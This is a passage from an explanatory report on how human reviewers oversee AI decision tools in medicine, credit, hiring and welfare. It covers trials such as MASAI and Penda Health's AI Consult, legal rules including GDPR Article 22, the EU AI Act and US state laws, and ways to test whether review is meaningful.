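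If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis to which the tool assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the tool gives a patient probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for a pulmonary embolism and 5% for everything else, the list contains only pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 100 scores. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and in that event her true diagnosis is on the list. (Ties can only make the list more likely to contain it.)

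A hospital could show the tool's advice when the list has one diagnosis and withhold it when the list has more. But the 90% is an average over all lists. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis. The method allows about 100 misses overall, and if all of them fell among those 600, one in six of the single diagnoses would be wrong. The hospital would have to measure the error rate of single diagnoses separately.

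The average can hide poor coverage for one group in the same way. If 900 of the patients are adults whose lists include the correct diagnosis 92% of the time, and 100 are children whose lists include it only 72% of the time, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The hospital can calibrate the tool separately for children, but it needs enough past cases to do so. With an allowed error rate of 10% and fewer than nine past cases, the tool can keep its guarantee only by listing every diagnosis.

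Equal coverage doesn't necessarily lead to equally good decisions either. In experiments for *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues gave people such lists and found that equalizing coverage across groups widened the differences in how much the lists helped. Equal coverage requires longer lists for groups that are harder for the model, and longer lists are less useful. The researchers recommend making the lists similar in length across groups.

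The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past cases. With only 99 cases, the true coverage at one hospital could easily be 87% or 93%. The guarantee no longer holds if the population changes. A new scanner or an epidemic can make the tool's scores worse on new patients than on the 99 past cases, and the lists will then omit the correct answer more than 10% of the time without any sign on the screen.

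### Sorting mammograms by risk

The best evidence from practice comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of mammography screening, in which the AI both sorted examinations and advised the radiologists reading them. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

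According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. If the other 10% had two, the average was 1.1 readings per woman, compared with two in standard screening. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured. The saving therefore depends mainly on where the programme sets the threshold for a second reader. A programme that sent the top 20% to two readers would save about 40%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, makes the same point about such trials in general and does not average their workload figures.

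The main risk is that a single reader misses a cancer that the AI scored low. Such a cancer may be diagnosed before the woman's next screening, as an interval cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final analysis, examines these cancers. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that the AI procedure was not appreciably worse, and they did.

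Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. However, sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that increase alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, had stayed the same. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, considers detecting the extra cancers a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to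 cause harm.

The MASAI trial supports using AI to decide which scans need a second radiologist. It did not test whether AI can read any scan without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read each scan.

### Interrupting only for a likely error

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the usual order of advice and decision. Its clinicians decide first, and a language model comments only if it detects a probable mistake. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the design.

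The tool, AI Consult, runs whenever a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she has to view and acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her decision. Penda's colours determine whether the clinician has to look at the advice, whereas the colours in the trial by Qazi and colleagues rated advice that the physicians could already see.

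Penda's staff spent much of their effort on the threshold for a red alert. The first versions raised an alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing. These alerts were defensible, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to work differently, and clinicians began to ignore alerts when there were too many. Penda therefore relaxed the rule for histories and kept it strict for missing vital signs. In Chow's terms, the penalty d for an interruption isn't fixed, because each unnecessary alert makes the clinician less likely to read the next one. An early version also checked the record too late, only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to go back on it.

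The study covered 39,849 visits and randomly assigned about half of the clinicians at each site to have AI Consult. Independent physicians, who didn't know which visits involved it, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in taking histories and ordering tests, but not clearly fewer in diagnosis or treatment. They left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as the control group, whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20%, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors grew. The change was probably good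 for patients, since Penda's staff had found the alerts sound. But the rate counts a justified override as a failure, and if the model were worse, the same pressure to resolve alerts would lead clinicians to follow more of its mistakes.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters also judged written notes, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve, so some of the gain may come from better record-keeping.

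In a later trial of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 visits. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. Failure included a return with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to higher-level care and a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

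The two studies don't contradict each other. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and a 13% cut in treatment errors would hardly produce that, since most patients in primary care recover anyway. The expert panel again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, but it remains unproven that patients recovered more often.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged only 284 of these responses justified. In at least 439 cases, clinicians failed to follow good advice fully and the panel judged their response unjustified. This minimum comes from subtracting all 82 alerts not judged safe and appropriate, and all 195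 cases of full compliance, from the 716 unjustified responses. One reason may be that this trial added no incentives to use the tool.

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 of these consultations in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The model made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared, at least in part, in the final notes. In 118 consultations, the model's advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes. Follow-up found no harm to patients. The later red alerts had a lower share of bad advice (4% against 8%), as one would hope from a tool that interrupts only for serious problems. The comparison is rough, because the prompts, model version and review method had all changed.

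### Errors the tool never refers

Deferral based on confidence catches errors only where the tool's confidence is low. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County sometimes recorded a zero for a family that had a history, and a zero would not by itself lower the model's confidence. The American health-care tool predicted cost accurately and would have kept most cases rather than deferring them, but cost was the wrong target. With either fault, deferral would have sent reviewers the wrong cases.

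The simplest protection is to refer some confident cases at random. Suppose a tool keeps 800 cases a day and refers 200 to reviewers. If the deployer also sends a random 40 of the 800 to a reviewer who can't see the tool's answer, the sample will reach 800 cases after 20 working days. If the tool was wrong in 40 of those, the deployer can estimate its error rate on the cases it keeps at 5%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. Without such a sample, the deployer may never learn that a tool with a stated confidence of 99% is wrong one time in 20. The sample adds a fifth to the reviewers' caseload, and the estimate is only as good as their judgement.

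The cases that a tool refers to a human reviewer are harder than average, so they may take longer to check. A reviewer who can check 48 cases a day at ten minutes each can check only 24 if they take 20 minutes each. If she is right on 80% of her cases and the tool is right on 99% of the cases it decides, a manager may also conclude that she is less reliable than the tool. A fair comparison would use the tool's accuracy on her cases, which might be only 50%.

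People may also take the absence of a warning as approval, which leads to errors of omission. Korom and colleagues compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour that AI Consult gave, or would have given, for the same part of the visit:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

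The colours are informative, but the raters judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact rates are uncertain. The table also includes visits in which the clinician saw no colours, so it can't show whether green ticks made clinicians less careful.

Penda added the tick because, without it, clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was coming. A blank screen would also have been ambiguous, since it could mean that the model had found nothing, was still running or had failed. A deployer could keep the tick and train staff on its measured error rate, so that they know a treatment plan marked green may still be wrong about one time in three.

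## What the law requires when a human makes the final decision

Penda Health could choose when its clinicians had to look at the tool's advice. Deployers that decide about credit, jobs or benefits have less freedom, because they have legal duties when they automate decisions about people. Under several laws, some of those duties no longer apply if a person makes the final decision. A lender can therefore avoid them by paying someone to sign off on decisions, unless the exemption also depends on what that person did before signing.

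### What "solely automated" means

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The National Law Review gives loss of income, refusal of credit and rejection of a job application as examples. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions that a law permits, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. Even when an exception applies, the person keeps some protection, such as a chance to contest the decision before a human.

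EU regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on each refusal. Under their joint guidelines, a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), repeats this passage but adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful.

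If the human review is meaningful, the decision falls outside Article 22 altogether, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final version of its guidance. Other GDPR duties remain, such as keeping personal data accurate. But because a company faces a prohibition if its review falls just short and has no further duties under Article 22 if it just passes, it has a strong reason to do the minimum review that counts as meaningful.

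### Scores that other people rely on

In case C-634/21, a bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the data, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Article 22 can therefore apply even though a human makes the final decision, according to a summary of the ruling in a paper from the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal.

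The Court wanted to close a gap that would have left the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen, and the agency could have declined to explain because it had made no decision.

It is less clear how strongly a bank has to draw on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Suppose another bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may be copying the score, or they may be reading each file and finding that 95 of these people can't afford the loan. A court would need to know what the officers would have decided without the score. A bank that always shows them the score has no record of that. EDPS proposes a cautious rule, though not as an interpretation of the law. Where reviewers rely heavily on a tool, the deployer should presume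 that the decision is automated and arrange oversight as if the tool were acting alone.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest fine so far for automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. CNIL, the French authority, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The violations ran from 2018 to 2022 and Uber has since stopped them, according to the authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

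Uber disputes part of this and is appealing. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine may be reduced or annulled. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, cites an analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines was annulled or under challenge.

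On the authority's version of the facts, nobody looked at the cases, so the legal question was easy. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how much human review would have been enough. Other platforms will now have a strong reason to add a person, because a clerk who spends 30 seconds on each deactivation costs very little compared with €825 million.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal makes explicit that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026.

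### New York City's narrow definition

A human role in the decision can take a hiring tool outside New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, but it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's judgement.

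An employer whose recruiters consider a score together with a CV and an interview can easily conclude that the law doesn't cover it. Nobody has to approve that conclusion, and the employer doesn't have to publish it. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its recruiters have enough discretion for the law not to apply.

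In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law anyway, because a candidate who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool ranked her.

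### Why a reviewer does not change a tool's status under the AI Act

Classification under the EU's AI Act starts with a tool's purpose, not with how people use its output. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a note from Malta's data protection authority, sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must pass an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment, credit, public benefits and law enforcement.

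The Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" under paragraph 70, because adding a person does not change what the system is for. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application. The guidelines also treat several systems as one if they jointly influence a decision about a person, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so splitting a tool into parts does not avoid the classification.

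The Act does have exceptions, which resemble New York's. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. In the guidelines' examples, software may qualify if it extracts facts from CVs or writes a job advertisement from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, but not if it scores applicants' answers or works out the necessary qualifications itself. No exception applies if the system profiles people.

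The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies, much as New York employers do. Unlike those employers, who could stay silent, the provider has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, which gives a regulator something to check. How well this works will depend on whether anyone reads the entries. The guidelines are still a draft. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that comments were due by 23 June and that it was unclear when the Commission would finish.

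### What the AI Act asks of the reviewer

For high-risk systems, the Act makes human oversight a duty and divides it between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the reviewer to:

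- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement in policing, migration and border control if it would be disproportionate.

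Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them, and tell people when a system with a listed use is used to help make decisions about them. A provider or deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

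Statutes rarely name a psychological tendency, and naming automation bias at least prevents a provider from pretending that it is not its concern. But the Act only requires that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness was not enough to protect the trained physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues. A provider could plausibly address the awareness requirement with a page in the manual and a training video. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but that requirement concerns the system without its reviewer. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

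These duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities get extra time to comply instead of an exemption. A deployer with an old and faulty tool might therefore face fewer duties if it keeps the tool unchanged than if it replaces it.

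### Information, power and motive

The Dutch authority is more concrete in its draft guidance, where it says a reviewer should be able to consider all the relevant information, including facts the algorithm doesn't process. For instance, an algorithm may treat an empty address field as a sign of fraud when the person has a protected address, or flag a huge amount caused by a misplaced comma. A reviewer who can phone the person will soon learn the real explanation. If she sees only the data the algorithm used and can't add anything, the authority thinks the decision may still count as solely automated. This fits the experiments, in which reviewers without information of their own added little or nothing.

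She also needs to know roughly how the algorithm works. The authority accepts that one person may not be able to master both a medical decision and the statistics behind a tool, and suggests that a team could divide the work. The design of the screen can also affect her decision. A risk score in red can suggest guilt before she has opened the file, and a choice between only "yes" and "no" can rule out a tailored solution that officials used to offer.

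The person making the final decision must be able to override the system in practice. One of the authority's examples is a manager who sees at once that an automatic alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to correct the system. People may also hold back because they fear punishment if an override turns out to be wrong.

A reviewer can have all of this and still be a poor safeguard because of what her employer wants. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override, and "fitting intentions". Articles 14 and 26 address the first three fairly directly but don't do much about the fourth. The Dutch guidance gives the hypothetical example of an insurance intermediary who tells both the algorithm's designers and the reviewers not to favour policyholders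 too often. Those reviewers may be well trained and free to override the tool, but they would use that freedom mostly to refuse claims the tool would have paid. They would probably still pass a legal test based on competence and authority.

### Newer rules in the United States, Italy and Britain

Several newer laws also depend on a human reviewer, but they differ in whether the reviewer sees the case before the decision or only after someone complains. The table compares these laws and gives the dates on which their duties apply.

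| Rule | When a person reviews | What the reviewer must do or have | What the affected person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's automated-decision regulations (1 January 2027) | Before the decision, if the business wants to stay outside the rules | Understand the output, weigh other relevant information, have authority to change the decision | Without such a reviewer: notice, access to information, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
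| California's SB 947 (1 July 2027) | Before discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output with other information | Notice, a description of her data, protection from retaliation |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (1 January 2027) | After an adverse decision, on request | Give the case meaningful review, where commercially reasonable | An account of the tool's role, correction of data, reconsideration |
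| Italy's Legislative Decree 179/2026 (23 October 2026) | Before the final decision about an employee | Effective and autonomous power to decide | An explanation; an unlawful dismissal is void |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | After a fully automated decision, on request | Be able to intervene in the decision | Information, a chance to contest, human review |

California's regulations have the same structure as Article 22. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing, credit and healthcare. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) sets out the three things a qualifying reviewer needs, which are listed in the table. A business with such a reviewer is not substantially replacing human judgement, so the regulations' duties don't apply to it. California's definition is clearer than New York's and demands more of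 the reviewer, but each business still judges for itself whether its reviewer meets it. A business that wrongly decides its reviewer qualifies won't send the notices that could alert people to the mistake.

The FDA's exemption depends on whether a doctor could check the advice. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, goes further by requiring a person to check an automated system's output when an employee faces discipline or dismissal. According to the National Law Review, the employer can't rely solely on the system, and a person has to evaluate and corroborate the decision using sources such as personnel records and peer reviews. If that person can't independently verify the system's output, the employer can't use the system at all.

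Corroboration has a weakness, though, because the reviewer is looking for evidence that supports the tool's output. Suppose a tool uses scanner data to mark a warehouse worker as slow, and his manager also described him as slow in his latest performance review. If the manager relied on the same scanner data, the performance review is not independent evidence. Even when the records are independent, a long enough personnel file will usually contain something unflattering. A better test would be to ask the reviewer what evidence would have changed her mind and whether she looked for it.

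Colorado's law covers tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, so an employer or lender can't avoid it merely by adding a human reviewer. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. The person can then ask for incorrect data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants and a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing every refusal would take 5,000 hours, or 250 hours if one in 20 applicants asks. A worse tool would probably lead more people to ask, and the lender could then more easily argue that reviewing every request isn't commercially reasonable.

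It is also uncertain when Colorado can enforce the law. The US Department of Justice intervened in a lawsuit against the state's earlier AI law, and a court order of 27 April 2026 also covers the replacement. The plaintiff has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to request an injunction. Under the order, the state's attorney general may not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The law remains valid in the meantime, but according to Legal 500 the bar on enforcement applies even to violations after 1 January 2027 if they fall within that period.

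Italy has the strongest remedy of the five. Under Article 41 of its decree, a person with effective and autonomous powers must make final decisions about hiring, changes to employment and dismissal, including performance assessments and disciplinary measures. Employees can't waive this by consenting. K&L Gates' *Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace* (2026) explains that if an employer breaches the rule, the dismissal or other decision is null and void. This helps the employee directly, unlike a fine, which goes to the state. An employer who expects to defend a dismissal in court also has good reason to keep evidence of what the decision-maker actually did.

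The same article excludes searching for and selecting candidates, including rejecting applicants at earlier stages. A company can therefore let a tool discard 990 of 1,000 applicants without triggering this rule, as long as a person decides whom to hire from the remaining ten. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to the 990. One practical argument for the exclusion is that a court can reinstate a dismissed employee but can't easily undo a rejection once somebody else has filled the post. But recruiters who never see the rejected applicants can't correct the tool's omissions, and most people encounter these tools at the screening stage.

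In Britain, by contrast, the 2025 Act permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health records. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, spoke to employers and found a need for more consistent human involvement and better monitoring for bias. The regulator expects employers to test regularly, with monthly bias reviews, and to tell candidates how they can challenge a decision. In draft guidance, open for consultation until 29 May 2026, it also urges caution about letting tools make final decisions instead of only analysing candidates' data.

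There is a case for the British approach. A company that may lawfully automate a decision has less reason to hire a token reviewer and can be open about what the tool does. A reviewer who hears a complaint also has the applicant's own account of what went wrong, which a reviewer who signs every case usually lacks. But by then the harm has already happened, and review on request only helps people who ask. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention. For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a dismissal, genuine review beforehand seems clearly better.

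### How a regulator could tell real review from nominal review

The Dutch tax administration uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and taxpayers for extra attention. When the Dutch data protection authority asked about them, the administration said that, by its own account, more than three quarters involved human intervention and almost 15% involved none. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), the annexes to a letter, the authority told the administration to find out whether the intervention was meaningful, and warned that time pressure or an unclear system could make a decision count as solely automated despite the intervention.

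The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to measure. If the logs show that an officer confirmed 60 refusals in an hour and each file had 20 pages, she didn't read them. Review times are much better for detecting nominal review than for proving real review, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. Averages can also mislead. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 90 cases and 20 minutes on each of the other ten averages just over two minutes per case, which might satisfy an inspector, although she barely glanced at nine cases in ten. Inspectors should therefore ask for the whole distribution of times. The Dutch guidance sensibly sets no ideal time, because a typing error takes less time to check than a claim of hardship.

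Override rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose reviewers at each of two agencies override 1% of a tool's recommendations. At the first agency the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, so the reviewers may be catching every error. At the second it is wrong in 20%, so they are catching at most one error in 20. A regulator who required an override rate of at least 5% would do harm at the first agency, because 1,000 cases would include ten errors but at least 50 overrides, and at least 40 of those would replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is suspicious unless the tool is extraordinarily accurate, but other rates mean little without an estimate of the tool's accuracy. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the successful bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the unsuccessful ones.

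A regulator could instead ask how the overrides turned out. This is a better measure, but it covers only the cases in which the reviewer acted. Suppose a lender's tool recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, and the reviewer overrides 20 of these refusals. If 18 of the 20 borrowers repay, she was right in 90% of her overrides. But if 300 of the other 980 applicants would also have repaid, she caught fewer than 6% of the tool's mistaken refusals. The lender can't see the ones she missed, because those applicants never got a loan. To find them, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people it meant to refuse, or ask independent assessors to re-examine a sample of the files without seeing the original decisions.

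Comparing a reviewer's first judgement with her final decision would show whether she has any influence of her own. The Dutch guidance suggests asking reviewers to make several decisions before the algorithm gives its output. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a reviewer's first judgement differs from the tool's in 200, but her final decision differs in only five. She has given way in at least 195 of the 200. Such a record could help a court decide whether a bank draws strongly on a score. It wouldn't show that she was wrong to give way, because if the tool is much more accurate than she is, deferring to it may produce better decisions, even though her role in them is close to nominal.

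The guidance also suggests adding randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 tax returns, and officers correct 300 of them. The administration adds 200 random returns from those the tool did not flag, without marking which are which. If the officers correct 60 of these, also 30%, then either the tool selects no better than chance or the officers find fault with returns regardless of what is in them. If they correct only ten, the tool probably selects better than chance, and the officers are probably not treating every return alike. This comparison is unreliable if officers can guess which returns are random. The administration can also use the sample to look for discrimination, by comparing the people the tool selects with those selected at random.

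Planted cases are the most direct test of whether a reviewer catches errors. A regulator could write them itself so that the deployer couldn't choose easy ones. If reviewers caught only 5 of 50 wrong recommendations, their true detection rate would almost certainly be below 25%, and it would be hard to call their review meaningful.

A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one, because reviewers who know that an inspection is under way will take more care than usual. A planted case also tests only whether a reviewer notices an error, not whether she would dare to act on it. The advisers in the Polish job centres might have identified many misclassified job seekers in a test and still not corrected real misclassifications, because their managers discouraged overrides. The regulator would also need to interview staff and look at what happened to those who had overridden the tool.

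Most of these measurements depend on records that the law doesn't clearly require. Article 26 of the AI Act covers logs that the system generates automatically, and these need not show how long a reviewer spent on a case, what she thought before she saw the advice or why she disagreed with it. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a match. Colorado requires developers and deployers to keep compliance records for three years, but these could show that a review took place without showing how good it was.

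Deployers also have a reason not to test how well their reviewers catch errors. If a lender runs such a test and learns that its reviewers catch one error in ten, it has produced evidence that its decisions are solely automated under Article 22, and perhaps unlawful. Without the test, it could go on describing their review as meaningful. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring every deployer of a high-risk tool to run these tests, and by giving those with poor results a fixed period to improve before fining them.

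## Limits on use, testing and withdrawal

A limit on a tool's use can prevent harm even when reviewers are rushed or afraid to disagree. If a police force is banned from using a certain kind of score, nobody has to notice when a score is wrong. But a limit also stops the tool from helping, and somebody has to choose the limit, enforce it and decide when the tool has failed.

### What a limit can restrict

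Lawmakers, providers and deployers can restrict a tool's purpose, the people it covers, its authority, the scale of its use or the time it runs.

| What the limit restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | EU law bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime from a profile alone |
| People covered | The developer of a hospital alert for sepsis advises against using scores from a patient's first hour without a blood count |
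| Authority | Health insurers in California may not let AI refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Scale | Amsterdam tried a welfare-fraud tool on nearly 1,600 applications before deciding whether to adopt it |
| Duration | Article 60 of the EU's AI Act limits real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, before they reach the market, to six months, with one possible extension of six months |

Laws rarely cap the number of decisions a tool may influence, so deployers mostly set the cap themselves. A cap is a simple way to limit the harm from a fault that nobody has found yet. If a tool wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, it harms ten people in a pilot of 500 and 10,000 in a national launch of 500,000.

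Staff need to know which people a tool does not cover. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can begin before the laboratory returns a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### Predicting crime from a profile

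The ban on crime prediction has applied since 2 February 2025, the date that Germany's network regulator gives in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. It is in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, break it into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
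2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence.
3. It relies solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

The ban exists because the authorities should judge people on what they have done rather than on a model's predictions about people like them. A police force therefore may not use age, address and debts to score every resident of a town for burglary risk.

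"Solely" here describes what the prediction is based on, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it describes how an organisation reaches its decision. Having an officer read the burglary scores and decide whom to visit does not make the scores lawful, because she has added no evidence of a burglary.

The ban has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For example, detectives who have a fingerprint from a burgled house and a witness who saw a van may use a tool to help them assess a suspect whom this evidence points to. The tool is then high-risk instead of banned, and the duties on oversight and accuracy apply. The exception requires information that does not come from the tool, and the experiments on reviewers also support using such information.

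The Commission's examples are looser than this wording suggests. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they include a system that flags suspicious behaviour in a crowd, provided a person meaningfully assesses the result. In that case the tool selects the person to be assessed, and the officer may know nothing about that person beyond what the tool flagged.

A provider might also try to get around the word "solely" by adding one more input. The guidelines require any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful, but courts will have to decide what that means in particular cases.

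According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban does not cover predictions about places, administrative offences or companies, or systems used exclusively for national security. A tool that predicts burglaries on a street may lead police to stop everyone who lives there, even though it has profiled nobody. The exclusion of administrative offences matters for welfare, where an incorrect application may breach benefit rules without being a crime.

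### Approving without the power to refuse

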